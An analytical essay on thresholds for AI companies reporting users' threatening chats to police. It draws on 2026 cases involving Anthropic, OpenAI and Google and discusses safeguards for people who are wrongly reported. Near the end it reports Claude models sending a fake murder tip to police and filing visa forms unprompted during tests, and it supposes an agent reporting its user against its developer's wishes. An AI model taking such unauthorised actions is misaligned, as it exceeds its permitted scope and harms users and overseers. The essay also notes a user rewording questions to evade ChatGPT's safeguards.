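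Anthropic was also the target of the threat. According to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarizes police records obtained by the *San Francisco Standard*, the company reported threats against its staff or offices at least nine times in 2026. Five of those threats came from conversations with Claude or its customer support service, and Anthropic gave police identifying information about the user in all five cases. In the rifle case, the employee who spoke to police was not worried for his own safety, but said the company takes threats seriously and wanted a record of the incident. When a report mainly serves as a record, B is small and C stays the same, so the threshold is high.

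Anthropic staff judged the threats differently in two of the other reports. In July a user wrote that they would take explosives to Anthropic's office that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and an emergency number, and Anthropic went to the police the next day, after the time of the threatened attack had passed. The company's analyst did not find the threat credible. In June a man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and considered the threat credible, even though the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man later told the *Standard* that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do". His case supports checking for further evidence before reporting, but background checks also intrude on users who may be innocent.

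#### The Florida woman who called Claude her diary

The Florida woman wrote her threat early on a Saturday morning and mentioned her new gun the next night, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. If people who would attack are ten times as likely as others to add a message like the second one, it raises a 2% probability of an attack to about 17%, which is above both police thresholds in the table. The factor of ten is a guess, and it may be too high in a state where buying a gun is ordinary.

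Her explanation that she uses AI like a diary bears more on whether she committed a crime than on whether she posed a danger. A diary can contain a real plan, but people do not usually threaten anyone by writing in one, since they don't expect the target to read it. Constantin reports that the charge falls under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The statute requires the writer to have sent or posted the threat in a way that lets another person view it. A court may have to decide whether the company's reviewers being able to read a chat with an AI system is enough to meet that condition.

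The report was almost certainly right if a real case means someone who wrote a threat, but nobody knows whether it was right if a real case means someone who would have attacked the sheriff's office. The first definition makes P close to 1 but B much smaller, because punishing someone for a sentence that only the company would have seen prevents little harm.

#### The man in Brazil

The Brazilian messages contained more than a threat. According to Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), a republished BBC article, the man named his son as a victim and wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill them both. Investigators say he researched poisons, including ricin, and reworded his questions to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. They believed he planned to kill the boy before June 20 and arrested him on June 19, three days after the federal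 justice ministry passed on the case. A visit seems justified under either set of values, because the case involved an identified child, a date and a search for means.

Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose. The head of the state's cybercrime police said this corroborated everything OpenAI had told them. The noose fits the suicide the man had described better than it fits an attack on his son, and the bottles are weak evidence until a laboratory identifies their contents.

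Custody is more serious than a visit, so it needs a higher probability. The man went home after 54 days because the investigation was slow, not because the police had cleared him. As of mid-September, they were still examining his phone for signs that he had contacted a killer. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone has begun to carry it out, and his lawyer argues that he only talked nonsense to a chatbot.

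The police also lack ChatGPT's replies. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), another republication of the BBC's reporting, adds that OpenAI did not explain why it left them out. A criminal lawyer told the BBC that a court would need the full exchange to see whether the chatbot had steered it. The replies could raise or lower P.

### Arguments for a lower threshold

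One argument for reporting more often is that a company sees only part of the evidence. The police may know about an earlier call to the same address, a restraining order or a gun licence. A message that justifies a 1% probability at OpenAI might justify 20% once the police combine it with their records, which they can do only if they receive the report. They can also decide to do nothing, so a report does not have to lead to a visit. This argument is strong where police quietly check their records first, but weaker where they send officers whenever a large technology company calls.

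Unlike a murder victim, a wrongly reported person can usually recover. The rule already accounts for this by making B large compared with C. But the argument fails for a suspect who kills himself, and the fathers in San Francisco and Houston did not recover everything they lost.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a low threshold for reporting. It requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities promptly once they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled how far this rule covers chatbots.

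Another expert interviewed by the BBC, a professor of digital law, said that a company may have an ethical and sometimes a legal duty to act when there is a particular victim, available means and an immediate risk. That standard would have covered the Brazilian case but probably not Tumbler Ridge, since OpenAI says its reviewers found no imminent planning there. A company that wants to catch cases like Tumbler Ridge has to act on weaker evidence and accept more false reports.

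### Arguments for a higher threshold

A company that files a false report bears little of the harm. Suppose that B is 10 and C is 1 for society as a whole, which gives the threshold of 9.1%. If the company expects blame for every missed case but bears only a tenth of the harm of a false report, it will behave as if the threshold were 1%. Missed cases lead to public apologies and lawsuits, while false accusations usually stay private because the accused have good reason not to talk about them. Tumbler Ridge made this imbalance larger, so OpenAI would probably have loosened its criteria whether or not that was the correct decision.

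Reporting can also reduce the number of people who can be helped. Users who know that a message about violent thoughts may bring the police might stop writing such messages, including to a chatbot that would have directed them to a counselor. B would then shrink for future cases. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for chatbots.

The criminal lawyer interviewed about the Brazilian case thought the report was defensible because the intended victim was an identifiable child. She wanted a mechanism for separating real threats from outbursts, fantasies and deliberate provocation, and warned that without one, police could investigate anyone simply because an AI had interpreted their words in a certain way. The technology news site Futurism pointed out that an impostor could write violent threats in someone else's name to send the police to that person, as people already do by telephone in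 swatting. A lower reporting threshold makes this easier because a less detailed fake is enough.

### Safeguards

Safeguards for the accused reduce C, the harm of a false report, which lowers the threshold. If better procedures halved C, the threshold for a police visit under the first set of values would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%. People who want more reports therefore have a reason to support these safeguards.

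A company could tell users that it has reported them, so that innocent people can explain themselves and correct the record. But immediate notice would also warn someone planning an attack or give them time to delete evidence. The company could instead notify the user after a fixed period or once the police close the case, with an extension if the police ask.

An appeal can restore an account and attach a correction to a police record, but it can't undo a police visit. It helps only if the company accepts outside evidence. Google refused to restore the father's account even after the police had found no crime. This suggests that, at a minimum, a police finding of innocence should lead to a new decision by someone who did not make the first one. The Digital Services Act already gives users in the EU a right to complain about bans, and it forbids companies to decide such complaints by software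 alone.

A company could publish how many users it flagged, how many it reported to the police, what the police concluded, and how many cases it estimates it missed. The Digital Services Act requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but not the results of police reports. Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police and does not count the reports Anthropic makes on its own initiative, according to a Tom's Hardware article quoted in *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (BeauHD, 2026). Rijo notes that OpenAI will decide for itself which findings in its planned safety reports count as "meaningful".

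Disclosure rules for AI systems that act on their own are developing separately. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests and that the White House now requires disclosure. That requirement seems aimed at unintended actions, so it might cover an agent that reported its user against its developer's wishes but not one built to report users.

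The 2026 cases suggest two more safeguards. A company should send the police the whole relevant conversation, including the AI's replies, because officers who receive only a summary or half the exchange can't correct the company's mistakes. When the company or its staff are the target, someone outside the company should review the decision, except in an emergency.

To apply the rule, an agent that files its own reports needs the probability that this particular user is a real case. Companies do not currently publish this probability, and reviewers rarely write it down. A developer could switch reporting off, have the agent state the probability before each decision, and then check whether about a tenth of the users it rates at 10% turn out to be real cases. Testing a threshold of 9.1% would take a few hundred rated cases with known outcomes. Testing 0.1% would take tens of thousands, and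 the developer would have to follow each one long enough to see whether anything happened.
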